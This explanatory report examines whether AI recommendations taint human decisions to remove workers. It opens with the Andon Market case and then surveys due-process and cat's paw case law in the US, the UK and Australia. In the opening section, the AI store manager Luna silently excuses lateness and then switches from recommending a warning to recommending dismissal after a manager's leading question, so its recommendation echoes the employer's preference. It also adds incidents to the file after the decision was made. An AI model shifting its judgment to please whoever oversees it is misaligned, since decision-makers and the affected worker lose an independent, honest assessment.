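# Whether AI recommendations taint human decisions to remove staff, auditors and contractors

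## How a removal is decided and where a recommendation enters

A removal is the ending of a person's job, contract or office by a *decision-maker*, the person or body that law or contract empowers to end it. The decision-maker rarely acts alone. A supervisor may propose the removal, an investigator's report may point towards it, or software may rank the person near the bottom of a list. A *recommender* is a person, body or AI system that proposes a removal but has no power to order it. Lawyers have long argued over what happens when a decision-maker accepts a recommendation that is biased, mistaken or secret. They worked out most of their answers for human recommenders, and employers now use AI systems in the same role.

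### The dismissal at Andon Market

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, was the site of an unusually well-documented case in the summer of 2026. Andon Labs, an AI research start-up, runs the shop through an AI agent named Luna, a language model with a corporate card, internet access, a phone, email and security cameras. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company gave Luna a budget of $100,000 and told it to design and open a store, choose the stock and hire the staff. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer, and it promised at the launch that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (Fortune, 2026). On 14 August the company announced in a blog post, *AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire*, that Luna had dismissed a worker. As far as the company knew, this was the first time an AI manager had dismissed anyone.

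Luna had written an employee handbook before the worker started. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that, under the handbook's attendance rule, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after a warning could bring reduced hours or dismissal. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's memory. The worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday while working alone. When the worker wrote that they would arrive at 10:45, Luna answered that this was "no problem at all", and the worker clocked in at 11:08. Assodigitale's *San Francisco, l'agente AI Luna licenzia per la prima volta un dipendente* (2026) reports that Luna logged six of the late arrivals, silently excused the other eleven, and issued no disciplinary notice for any of them.

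Staff at Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found the rule and proposed a documented verbal warning, since there was "no prior formal step on file", but said it would go further if staff thought it was taking the problem too lightly. Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), in Time magazine, describes what came next, based on the store's management logs, and The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* summarises that article. A staff member told Luna that there had already been several conversations about the lateness offline, and wrote: "I want you to think about if this is really the right fit." Lukas Petersson, the company's chief executive, later conceded to Time that this was "a leading question" that signalled the outcome he wanted.

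Luna reviewed the employee's whole record. Besides the lateness, the record showed that the employee had bought snacks on the company card despite a ban, ignored instructions, and been absent from the shop floor without telling a colleague. Luna recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reported that human staff reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. According to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a person had to deliver it.

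Reports differ on which model is behind Luna. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* gives it as Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Andon Labs itself named Claude Opus 4.8, also made by Anthropic, and the company is the better authority on its own system. People disagree less about whether the worker deserved to be fired. Petersson thought that a human manager would have acted much sooner, and so did a co-worker whom Time interviewed. The case is interesting for how the company reached the decision.

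### The stages of a removal

A full removal has seven stages: gathering the facts, scoring or weighing them, recommending an outcome, hearing the person concerned, deciding, giving reasons, and hearing any appeal. Small employers combine several of these stages and skip others. The stages are still worth separating, because a later stage corrects an earlier mistake only if whoever runs it checks the basis for the documents they receive.

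Every newspaper printed the figure of 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts, which is a finding of fact. But the handbook counted only *unexcused* late arrivals, and Luna had excused eleven of them, so on a strict reading only six counted under the store's own rule. Six may still have been enough for a written warning. However, a decision-maker who saw only "17 of 23" would have received a fact combined with a judgment about it, with no sign that the recommender had applied the rule loosely for months and then strictly in one afternoon.

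The hearing stage is the least documented in the published record. The quoted logs include what staff told Luna about their conversations with the worker, but not what the worker said in reply or whether anyone put Luna's case for dismissal to the worker before the company acted on it. Staff may well have done this in person. If so, the worker's answer reached the decision-maker without passing through Luna, which is fine as long as the decision-maker still had an open mind.

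News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) repeats Petersson's statement to Business Insider that the lab would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, but saw no need to here because the firing was warranted. Such a test works as a veto. A reviewer who asks only whether a dismissal is unlawful or wrong will let through dismissals that the same reviewer would not have ordered if asked whether the person should go. Andon Labs seems to have asked both questions, since Petersson also defended the dismissal on its merits, but many organisations that put a human at the end of an automated process ask only the first.

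Luna also kept adding to the file after the company had approved the removal. When the worker left the shop empty with its door open, Luna recorded a "significant performance issue" that it said reinforced "the separation already greenlit". The incident was real and serious, but it could not have been a reason for a decision already made. Anyone hearing an appeal would need the dates to distinguish the reasons for the removal from material added later.

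At Andon Market, the AI and the company influenced each other. The usual worry about AI recommendations is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence calls for. Here the AI, Luna, first shifted towards the company's view. Luna proposed a warning, the company hinted at dismissal, Luna then proposed dismissal, and the company approved it. An employer in that position receives a recommendation that looks like a second opinion but repeats its own preference.

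In fairness to Andon Labs, the hint came with news of earlier warnings. This was a proper ground for changing the recommendation, because the handbook made dismissal a possible penalty for lateness after a warning. The Indian Express describes the warnings as offline conversations about lateness, while Assodigitale describes formal talks that included a written warning, which would satisfy the handbook far more clearly. The exchange doesn't show whether the information or the hint changed Luna's answer. Andon Labs replayed the scenario on seven leading models and reported that the most advanced reached Luna's verdict while weaker ones hesitated more. Comparing models doesn't separate the effect of the information from that of the hint. That would require rerunning the scenario with the news of the warnings but without the question about fit.

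### Three senses of taint

People who call a decision "tainted" by a recommendation may mean that the decision is invalid, unlawful or unfair. These are different claims, and much of the disagreement about AI and dismissal comes from confusing them.

An *invalid* removal has no legal effect, so in law the person never left the post. The standard British example is *Ridge v Baldwin* (1964). A jury had acquitted Charles Ridge, the chief constable of Brighton, of conspiracy, but the trial judge had publicly criticised his leadership of the force. The police committee had the power to dismiss him, but did so without telling him the charges or hearing him. The House of Lords held the dismissal void. The judge had no say over Ridge's job, and his remarks were not improper in themselves. The dismissal was defective because the committee acted on those remarks, and on the evidence at the trial, without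 letting Ridge answer.

An *unlawful* removal takes effect but breaches a legal duty, and the employer may have to pay damages or take the person back. Suppose attendance software counts every absence alike and recommends dismissing a worker whose absences were protected medical leave, and a manager with full authority approves. The worker loses the job, but a US employer covered by the Family and Medical Leave Act has broken the law, because the Act forbids counting such leave against an employee and the manager's authority is no defence.

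An *unfair* removal treats the person badly, whether or not a court would intervene. The Andon Market dismissal is an example. An employer that answers lateness with "no problem at all" for weeks, then adds up the same late arrivals as grounds for dismissal, has given the worker reason to complain even if it broke no law. In the United Kingdom, "unfair dismissal" is a statutory wrong, so a dismissal that is unfair in that sense counts as unlawful in this report.

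### Who is owed a procedure

The legal effect of a bad recommendation depends first on whether the person removed had a right to a procedure that the recommendation could taint. Many people who lose their jobs have no such right.

The US Constitution forbids government to take a person's property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court treats some public jobs as property. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), an employee has a *property interest* in a job only if they have a legitimate claim of entitlement to it, which usually comes from a statute or contract that allows dismissal only for cause. A Wisconsin state university had hired David Roth to teach for one year. He had no such claim, so the university did not have to give him reasons or a hearing when it declined to renew his appointment.

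*Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) settled what government owes to employees who have a property interest in their jobs. James Loudermill, a security guard for the school board, had stated on his application that he had no felony conviction. The board discovered a conviction for grand larceny and dismissed him for dishonesty without first asking him about it. He said he had thought the offence was a misdemeanour. Ohio law protected employees of his class from dismissal without cause, but it offered only an appeal afterwards and no hearing beforehand. The board argued that a legislature that creates a right to a job may also define the procedure for ending it. The Court disagreed, holding that state law determines whether the property interest exists but the Constitution determines what procedure protects it. Before removal, the employee must have notice of the charges, an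 explanation of the employer's evidence, and a chance to respond.

This hearing can be brief. Where a fuller one follows, the Court required only "an initial check against mistaken decisions", enough to establish reasonable grounds for believing the charges. It required that much because the need for dismissal may be unclear even when the facts are clear, and the employee's one real chance to appeal to the decision-maker's discretion comes before the dismissal takes effect. If the decision-maker has already adopted the recommender's conclusion, the employee has little discretion left to appeal to. However, *Loudermill* did not say that the person conducting this early hearing must be impartial, and lower courts have mostly not required impartiality where a neutral body hears the case later.

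The worker at Andon Market could not have relied on any of this, because due process binds government and Andon Labs is a private company. California presumes that a job with no fixed term is *at-will*, meaning that either side may end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Every other US state except Montana has much the same presumption. An at-will worker has no general right to see or answer the evidence, so a manager who approves an AI recommendation without reading it does not breach a duty to the worker by that alone.

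An at-will worker is still protected against dismissal for forbidden reasons, such as race or retaliation for reporting a crime, and by whatever the contract adds. *From Hire to Fire*, an article from the University of Miami's business law review, warns that AI-based firing can lead to claims for wrongful termination, but an at-will worker must base such a claim on one of these protections. In *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), the California Supreme Court accepted that an employer's written personnel policies may help to prove an implied promise to dismiss only for certain reasons or by certain steps, although an express at-will agreement will usually defeat the argument. Luna's attendance rule, which provided for a warning before dismissal, might therefore have bound the company even though the company forgot it. Measures such as California's SB 947 aim instead to impose duties on employers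 when they use the software, whatever the worker's contract provides.

British employees in private firms have more protection. After a qualifying period, the Employment Rights Act 1996 requires the employer to show a fair reason for dismissing them. A tribunal then decides whether the employer acted reasonably in relying on that reason, and it considers the investigation, any warnings and the hearing, so Andon Market would have had to produce its warnings if it were in Britain.

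Contractors mostly have only the protections in their contracts, such as a notice period or a list of grounds for termination, and their usual remedy is money. Protections for office-holders, such as chief constables, auditors and inspectors general, vary more than those for any other group. A statute may let the appointing authority remove them at pleasure or only for stated causes, and the Lords in *Ridge* made the right to a hearing depend on that difference. Office-holders also sometimes oversee the people who want them removed.

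### The competing views

There are five main views on how a flawed recommendation affects a removal. The most permissive is that a removal is sound if the person who ordered it had the authority to do so, whatever advice prompted them. Many courts and scholars instead hold that an improper recommendation makes the decision improper too, unless the decision-maker reached the same result independently. Another view is that the fault lies in secrecy, so a removal is wrong when the decision-maker relied on material that the person removed never had a chance to answer. Sceptics of human oversight argue that approval proves little, because people who review a machine's proposals tend to accept them, and a signature doesn't show whether the signer considered the decision. Defenders of the practice reply that recommendations improve decisions, because managers without structured advice rely on memory,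 mood and favouritism.

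## The view that a decision is sound if an authorised person made it

On the most permissive view of recommendations, a court should ask whether the person who signed a decision had the power to make it, not where the idea came from. The head of a large organisation signs far more decisions than one person could prepare, so staff gather the facts, draft the findings and usually propose the answer. If advice alone could invalidate a decision, few decisions of any ministry or large company would stand. Employers reason the same way when they point to the human who approved a dismissal, as Meta did when it said that people made its layoff decisions.

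Another argument for the view is that it holds a named signer responsible. The affected person then has someone to challenge, and the organisation has someone to discipline. If courts traced each decision back to whoever first suggested it, the signer could blame a clerk or a program.

### Deciding through officials

The House of Lords accepted this reasoning in *Local Government Board v Arlidge* (decided 1914, reported 1915). Hampstead Borough Council had ordered a house closed as unfit to live in, and Arlidge, the leaseholder, appealed to the Local Government Board, a central government department. An inspector held a public inquiry and wrote a report, which the board considered before ruling against Arlidge. He complained that he had never seen the report and had no hearing before the official who decided, whom the board did not name. The board's methods had already drawn criticism in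 Parliament, where an MP asked about decisions that rested on unsworn testimony and inspectors' confidential reports (Hansard, 1911).

The Lords upheld the board. Viscount Haldane, the Lord Chancellor, reasoned that a minister answers to Parliament for everything the department does. He added that the work is too much for one person, so the minister must be free to have officials gather material, provided the department acts in good faith and listens fairly to both sides. Lord Shaw called it "wholly unfounded" to assume that natural justice, the common-law duty to decide fairly, requires the methods of a court.

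Haldane had in mind a department of people who answer to one another. A minister can question an inspector about a doubtful finding and dismiss one who invents evidence. An AI system that ranks staff for removal does some of an inspector's work, but nobody can discipline it, and its users may not be able to find out why it ranked one person below another. A defender of the view can reply that the minister's responsibility never depended on the inspector's, and that a minister who answers for the result either way has reason to choose good inspectors or good software.

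### The Morgan cases

American judges required more than an authorised person's signature. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees that market agencies could charge for trading livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner took the evidence and the Acting Secretary heard the oral argument. The Secretary then signed the order, which contained the words "careful consideration of the entire record". In fifty lawsuits, the agencies alleged that he had read neither the evidence nor their briefs, and knew of the case only from talking to his staff.

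The government's reply remains one of the best short defences of the view. It said that letting losing parties challenge an order by alleging that the signer had deliberated too little was a "novel and dangerous doctrine", because they could then summon officials to court until administration came to a halt. It argued that the law should presume officials are conscientious, and that it was enough for them to take full legal responsibility for their decisions. It also argued that the agencies' reasoning had an awkward consequence, since if the Secretary had to hear the lawyers in person, he had an even stronger duty to hear the witnesses.

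Chief Justice Hughes rejected this view where a statute requires a "full hearing". He wrote that the duty to weigh evidence falls on a person, not a department, so "the one who decides must hear". He allowed examiners to take evidence, "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it, and lawyers to argue in writing. But the official who makes the findings must "consider and appraise" the evidence that supports those findings.

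Hughes objected above all to separating knowledge of the case from responsibility for the decision. If the Assistant Secretary, who was Acting Secretary at the argument, had also made the order, the only issue would have been whether the Secretary could delegate the task. Instead, the Secretary took responsibility for the order, allegedly without having heard or read anything, while the Assistant Secretary who had heard the argument took none. A manager who approves an AI system's recommendation without reading it creates the same split, and the system cannot take responsibility even if the manager wants to delegate it.

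The ruling is narrower than its most famous sentence suggests. Hughes applied it to proceedings that resemble a trial and contrasted them with "purely executive action", which is how governments carry out many removals. He distinguished *Arlidge* as a case about a different kind of administrative action.

Later courts interpreted the permission to rely on staff broadly. In *Southern Garment Mfrs. Ass'n v. Fleming*, an appeal court let a subordinate of the federal wage administrator preside at a hearing, partly because the agency's work was so extensive and varied. In *Opp Cotton Mills* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a minimum wage that an industry committee had recommended and the same administrator had approved. By statute, he could accept or reject the committee's figure but could not substitute his own. This resembles an arrangement in which software makes a recommendation and a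 human can only approve or veto it. However, the committee's report was the basis of a public hearing, so the mills could see the recommendation and challenge it before the administrator acted.

The *Morgan* dispute went back for trial, where the Secretary and several assistants testified about how they had handled the case. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Supreme Court voided the order on another ground, that the agencies had not had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's claims. It added that courts should not probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required.

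By 1941 the dispute was in its eleventh year, and the Secretary had made a new order that would determine who received more than half a million dollars in fees. A lower court had let the agencies question him at length about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his staff. They emphasised a memorandum, which he had disregarded, from one of his own officials urging points in their favour. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". Litigants may not question a judge about how he reached a judgment, and Frankfurter thought the same should apply to officials doing similar work, whom courts should assume to be "men of conscience and intellectual discipline".

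Frankfurter quoted the 1938 statement about mental processes without its condition that the official must have given the required hearing, even though the agencies had originally complained that this condition was not met. If the 1941 ruling is read without the condition, it can protect both an official who considered the case badly and one who did not consider it at all.

Justice Roberts dissented on other grounds, but he relied on a kind of evidence that will be plentiful in AI cases. The examiner's new report repeated the exact rates of 1933 and, with one immaterial exception, every earlier cost finding to the fourth decimal place, although conditions at the market had changed. Roberts inferred that the Secretary had not really considered the changes. The majority was satisfied that the findings accounted for them and declined to examine the Secretary's reasoning further.

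### One body as investigator and judge

In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court extended its trust in officials to bodies that judge cases they have investigated themselves. Wisconsin's medical board had investigated whether Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, had practised under another name, let an unlicensed doctor operate at his clinic, and split fees. The board then scheduled a hearing before its own members on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. The justices reasoned that judges issue arrest warrants and later preside at the trial, and nobody assumes that issuing the warrant has biased them.

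Under *Withrow*, a challenger must overcome "a presumption of honesty and integrity" in those who decide. If the same people may investigate, form a provisional view and then rule, it is hard to argue that a separate recommender's firm opinion disqualifies the person who receives it. The Court recognised that the risk of bias is too high in some cases, such as when a decision-maker has money at stake or has suffered personal abuse from the party. It distinguished an earlier case in which a judge questioned witnesses in secret and then convicted them of contempt, probably relying on impressions that no one could test by cross-examination. Larkin's lawyer, by contrast, had attended the investigative hearings and knew the evidence.

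Automation bias does not fit this presumption well, because even an honest reviewer may trust a score too much. But the Court also said that a challenger could succeed "under a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness". Under that wording, a dismissed official could offer experimental evidence on how reviewers treat machine output, though the evidence would have to show a serious risk of prejudgment in the procedure at issue. Wisconsin's board won its appeal, but it had already complied with the lower court's ruling by assigning each investigation to one member and keeping the others away from it.

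### An official who listens and can choose otherwise

Even on this permissive view, the authorised person must listen and have the power to decide. The clearest modern statement of this for employment is *Decision-Maker Must Listen and Have Power to Decide*, a guide from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against removal. A *proposing official* puts forward the removal, and a *deciding official* rules on it after the employee replies. The same person may fill both roles in misconduct cases under chapter 75 of the civil service statute, but performance cases under chapter 43 need the agreement of someone senior to the proposer. The deciding official may know the employee's history, already favour some action, and lean towards a severe penalty.

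The official must still consider the employee's reply and be able to act on it. According to the Board, failing to read a written reply violates due process, and so does a reply procedure in which no one listening can affect the outcome.

*Bruce D. Lange v. Department of Justice* (2013) is a clear example of the Merit Systems Protection Board tolerating a deciding official's prior involvement in a case. Lange, a federal drug enforcement agent, admitted to having a sexual relationship with a confidential informant and making false statements about it. The official who removed him had earlier been a supervisor in the internal affairs office that investigated Lange, had briefed the inspector general's office on the case, and had received a memorandum on the final report. An administrative judge reversed the removal for that reason. The Board disagreed because the official had not relied on anything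 he learned in that role.

The Board was less sure about the official's penalty worksheet, which listed a 2004 reprimand that the removal notice had left out. The official testified that he had not held the reprimand against Lange, but his decision letter said he had considered all the relevant factors. The Board sent the case back for the administrative judge to decide what the official had actually relied on. The Board was asking an official to explain his reasons, which the Supreme Court had refused to let the Kansas City agencies do.

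The official can choose another outcome only where one is feasible. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Joan Ryan v. Department of Homeland Security* describes the employee's right as a chance to appeal to an official with authority to select another outcome, "to the extent an alternative penalty may have been feasible". The Board took this rule from its decision in *Alexander Buelna v. Department of Homeland Security*. Buelna's agency had suspended him without pay after suspending his security clearance. He had asked to stay on administrative leave until his clearance was settled.

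In *Hornseth v. Navy*, the Federal Circuit, which hears these appeals, removed even that requirement in security clearance cases. FEDmanager's *Federal Circuit* sets out the facts. Shawn Hornseth worked at a naval shipyard where every post required a clearance, and the Navy suspended his after learning that he had used marijuana. A supervisor, Charlie Combs, had to decide whether to suspend him from work indefinitely. Combs consulted human resources staff, who drafted the decision he signed. The consultations mainly concerned jobs that needed no clearance, according to Justia's *Hornseth v. Department of the Navy* (2019). Hornseth argued that his right to reply was an empty formality because Combs could not choose any other outcome.

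The court held that Combs needed no alternative. In clearance cases it asks only whether the job required a clearance, whether the employee lost it, and whether the agency followed the statutory steps of notice, reply and written decision. It also found that the private consultations did not violate due process, because they gave Combs no new information. The decision was not invalid just because human resources had written it.

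In a case like Hornseth's, the clearance decision is the important one, and it leaves the deciding official little to decide. An employer could create the same arrangement with software by making a passing score a condition of the job and asking a manager only to confirm that the worker failed. The clearance rule gives such an employer little help, because it rests on judges' reluctance to second-guess the executive on national security.

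Grieshammer's *Due Process Concerns Dismissed in Removal for Failure to Maintain Employment Condition* describes a more useful precedent for the employer, involving a hospital chaplain. The Department of Veterans Affairs told the Catholic archdiocese for the military about a homily in which the chaplain described hitting two teenage burglars. The archdiocese withdrew its endorsement of him without giving a reason, and the department removed him because the job required the endorsement. The Merit Systems Protection Board held that he had no property interest in the endorsement, and so no right to the evidence behind its withdrawal. An employer might argue that the same reasoning covers a commercial certificate or risk score. A court could answer that judges have special reasons not to interfere with religious endorsements.

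### Whether there was a decision at all

A signature or letterhead does not always mean that someone made a decision. Judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed on this point in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. The officer in charge, Mr Celantano, entered some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, which he did not read before it went out, stated that the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". Pintarich paid the whole sum on the due date, but the tax office later waived only a very small part of the interest. He argued that the letter had already waived the rest, and that the office could not decide the matter twice.

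All three judges, like Pintarich, read the letter as an agreement to take the lump sum in full settlement. But AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. There was therefore no decision, and the tax office could decide afresh.

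Justice Kerr, dissenting, agreed that decisions generally have both elements, but thought that a person can make a decision without explicit mental engagement, or make a different one from what they intended. According to Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, his main concern was that an agency could disown a written decision just by saying its official had been thinking something else. He also found it artificial that the tax office could disregard the waiver but treat the payment arrangement in the same letter as binding. Pintarich tried to take the case to the High Court but failed.

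The majority's test has an attractive result when applied to removals. If software generated and sent a dismissal letter to a public servant whose case nobody had considered, there would be no decision and the person would still hold the post. The taint in that case is invalidity in the strictest sense. But a manager who glances at a recommendation and clicks "approve" has reached a conclusion, however poor the reasons, which would probably satisfy the test.

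The test can also reward carelessness. In *Pintarich* the agency won by proving that its officer had not read the letter, and an agency whose software had told an employee that their job was safe could try the same argument. Kerr's approach is better on this point because it treats the unread letter as a decision that a court can review and, if the law requires, set aside. The organisation that chose to automate therefore bears the risk.

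### Proving that an official merely adopted an output

If courts will not ask how an official reasoned, a dismissed person seems unable to prove that the official copied an AI system's answer. The presumption of good faith puts the burden of proof on the dismissed person, and the 1941 ruling keeps them from questioning the official, who is the obvious witness. Together, these rules could protect a decision that the official signed without thinking about it, but the protection has several gaps.

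It covers only government decision-makers. A private manager accused of discrimination or retaliation can expect questions under oath about why the worker was dismissed and what the software contributed. At Andon Market, the management logs already showed how the company reached its decision, so the worker's difficulty would have been finding a legal claim.

Courts still allow some inquiry when the decision-maker is an official. Hughes held in 1936 that an official's own account of the procedure is not conclusive, because otherwise the statute's conditions could be "set at naught by mere assertion". In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court said that officials who had made no formal findings might have to testify to explain a decision. Where findings exist, a challenger must first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. In *Department of Commerce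 v. New York* (2019), the Court examined internal records and concluded that the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was contrived. Specialist tribunals go further, as *Lange* illustrates. The tax office's defence in *Pintarich* depended on Celantano's testimony about what he had and had not decided.

Courts could distinguish whether an official considered the evidence from how the official weighed it. The 1936 ruling concerns the first question, and the rule about mental processes makes most sense for the second. Frankfurter did not keep the two separate, because he also disapproved of questions about how much of the record the Secretary had studied. But software records can often answer the first question without anyone's testimony. An access log may show that a manager never opened the employee's reply, or approved a 60-page file after 20 seconds. A US court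 faced the related question of who had really decided in the case of the cancelled humanities grants.

Matching text is weaker evidence than an access log. A careful reviewer may read everything and then sign a good draft unchanged, as judges sometimes do with a clerk's work, and the identical figures in the stockyard case did not persuade the majority. Evidence that the official had no opportunity to consider the reply is much harder to explain away. The challenger still has to obtain the logs, and an agency may resist by calling its prompts and drafts internal deliberations. If a court requires signs of bad faith before it orders disclosure, the challenger may be unable to show them without the logs.

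## The view that an improper recommendation passes its fault to the decision

Many courts hold an employer responsible for a removal that a biased recommender brought about, even when the person who signed it was honest and had full authority. They reason that a supervisor who wants to remove someone for a forbidden reason can do so as easily with a damaging report as with a dismissal letter. If only the signer's motives mattered, an employer could escape discrimination law by giving the power to dismiss to someone who had never met the staff.

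### From *Shager* to *Staub*

American lawyers call the doctrine *cat's paw liability*. It makes an employer liable when a biased subordinate causes an unbiased decision-maker to act against an employee. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire, then takes them and leaves the cat with burnt paws. Judge Richard Posner brought the phrase into employment law in *Shager v. Upjohn Company* (1990).

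Ralph Shager, who was in his fifties, sold seed in Wisconsin for the Asgrow Seed Company. His district manager, John Lehnst, was about fifteen years younger. Lehnst gave Shager the poorest territory in the state and the richest to a 29-year-old recruit with no experience in the business. Shager beat his sales targets and the recruit missed his, but Lehnst rated both men's sales marginal and made excuses only for the younger one. He then put Shager on probation for failings in collecting debts and managing salesmen, and recommended his dismissal to the company's Career Path Committee, which agreed. Nobody had evidence that any committee member was prejudiced against older workers.

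Asgrow argued that the committee's innocence protected the company. Posner noted that the committee's discussion had been brief, and that no member who gave evidence could remember it. Such a committee, he wrote, is "apt to defer to the judgment of the man on the spot". If it had merely passed on Lehnst's prejudice, it protected the company no more than the secretary who typed the dismissal papers would. But if it had made up its own mind for untainted reasons, Shager would lose. Posner left it to a trial to decide which had happened.

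Federal appeals courts then disagreed for two decades about how much influence a biased subordinate needed to have on a decision for the employer to be liable. The U.S. Supreme Court took up the issue in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented covering for his military duties and asked a co-worker to help her "get rid of him". Her boss, Michael Korenchuk, called the duties a waste of taxpayers' money. In January 2004 Mulally gave Staub a written warning for leaving his work area, under a rule that he said did not exist. The warning ordered him to report to Mulally or Korenchuk whenever he had no patients. In April, Korenchuk told Linda Buck, the head of human resources, that Staub had left his desk without telling a supervisor. Staub said he had left a voicemail.

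Buck, who had no hostility to the military, read Staub's personnel file and dismissed him for ignoring the warning. Staub filed a grievance alleging that Mulally had invented the grounds for the warning. Buck never asked Mulally about this and upheld her decision. A jury awarded Staub $57,640, but the appeals court overturned the verdict. Under its test, the employer was liable only if the decision-maker had relied blindly on the biased supervisor, and Buck had at least looked at the file and spoken to another colleague.

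Justice Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected that test and set out three elements. The supervisor must act from a motive the law forbids, here hostility to military service, and must intend the act to cause a removal or other penalty. The act must also be a *proximate cause* of the penalty, meaning the connection is reasonably direct and not remote or accidental. Buck's use of her own judgment did not break the connection, because an event can have several proximate causes, and anyone who sends a damaging report to human resources can foresee that the department will act on it.

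The intent requirement excludes some cases that look just as unfair. Staub had argued for a wider rule, under which a biased entry in his file would be enough even if its writer never meant to get him dismissed. Scalia thought it "a considerable stretch" to say that bias had *motivated* the dismissal in such a case, even though the bias had helped cause it. Under the intent requirement, a prejudiced manager who marks someone down every year without wanting them to leave might cause a dismissal years later without making the employer liable.

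The statute in *Staub* protects reservists and requires only that the forbidden motive be one factor in the dismissal. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal discrimination statute, has very similar wording on race and sex. But a worker claiming age discrimination or retaliation must show that the dismissal would not have happened without the forbidden reason. A supervisor's honest mistake, or a personal grudge with no unlawful basis, does not count as a forbidden reason under any of these statutes.

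### When an investigation breaks the chain

Proctor Hospital also argued that an employer should not be liable once its decision-maker has independently investigated the employee's complaint of bias and rejected it. Scalia declined to make this a fixed rule. The employer escapes liability if the investigation leads to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act, which the employer must prove under the statute in *Staub*. But if the investigator considers the biased report without finding that the dismissal was "entirely justified" apart from it, the report may still be a cause. Scalia added that an investigator who relies on facts from the biased supervisor has in effect handed part of the fact-finding to that supervisor.

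This last point also applies to software. A manager who checks an AI system's recommendation against a dashboard compiled by the same system has looked at more documents but is still relying on that system's account of the facts.

In *Woods v. City of Berwyn* (2015), an inquiry broke the causal link between a recommendation and a dismissal. An Illinois fire chief recommended that the local Board of Fire and Police Commissioners dismiss Woods, a firefighter, who later sued, claiming that the chief was biased against him. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *The Cat Fights Back* recounts that the board investigated independently before it dismissed him, and that the appeals court refused to treat it as an "unwitting dupe". The board had used formal hearing procedures, so its members could judge the evidence without relying on the chief's version. In *Sinha v. Bradley University*, the same court rejected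 a claim by a department chair who said that his dean had given the provost a false account of him. Axley's *University Professor's Age Bias Claim Rejected Under 'Cat's Paw' Theory of Liability* notes that only the provost had the power to remove him.

An investigation can confirm every fact in a recommendation and still miss the bias, because a biased recommender may report real faults but choose whose faults to report. Shager did have trouble collecting debts, but Lehnst suspiciously excused a weaker performer, and a committee that examined only Shager's file would not have seen that. To find out whether a dismissal was justified apart from the recommendation, an employer has to check how it treated other people with similar records. The same holds for *corroboration* of an AI system's output, which means checking it against the underlying data or other evidence. If software flags one employee's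 missed deadlines and overlooks a colleague's, confirming the first employee's missed deadlines shows that the flag was accurate but not that the software treated both employees alike.

Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed that Staub should win but objected to the majority's reasoning. He thought a motive must belong to whoever makes the decision. An official who merely approves a recommendation, or who is warned of bias and does not look into it, has in practice delegated the decision to the recommender, so the recommender's motive counts. But an official who investigates reasonably and finds no good ground to doubt the information has made the decision personally, and the employer should not be liable. Alito compared that official to a judge who believes a witness. Scalia answered that a witness is an outsider to the dispute, whereas the biased supervisor and the decision-maker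 both act for the employer.

Alito's rule is more lenient toward careful employers, and it gives them a reason to set up proper grievance procedures. Its weakness is that a careful inquiry into false information may still reach the wrong answer, and the dismissed worker then suffers for a bias that the employer's own supervisor introduced.

The recommender can also be personally liable under some statutes. Foley & Lardner's *Employees Can Be Personally Liable for Retaliation Under "Cat's Paw" Theory* describes *Smith v. Bray* (2012), in which a federal appeals court allowed such claims under an 1866 civil rights law. Managers and human resources staff risk paying damages themselves if they deliberately cause an employer to retaliate against someone for opposing race discrimination. This risk does not deter an AI system, although it may deter the person who instructs it.

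### Britain: hidden reasons and rewritten reports

British courts reach the American result in some dismissals but not in others. In *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019), Kam Jhuti told her line manager that colleagues seemed to be breaking the rules on customer incentives. He pressed her to withdraw the allegation, then set her targets and meetings that created a false picture of poor performance. Royal Mail asked another manager, Pauline Vickers, to decide whether Jhuti should stay. Jhuti was too ill to meet her. Vickers asked the line manager about the allegation, accepted his assurance that Jhuti had withdrawn it, and dismissed Jhuti for what she honestly believed was poor performance.

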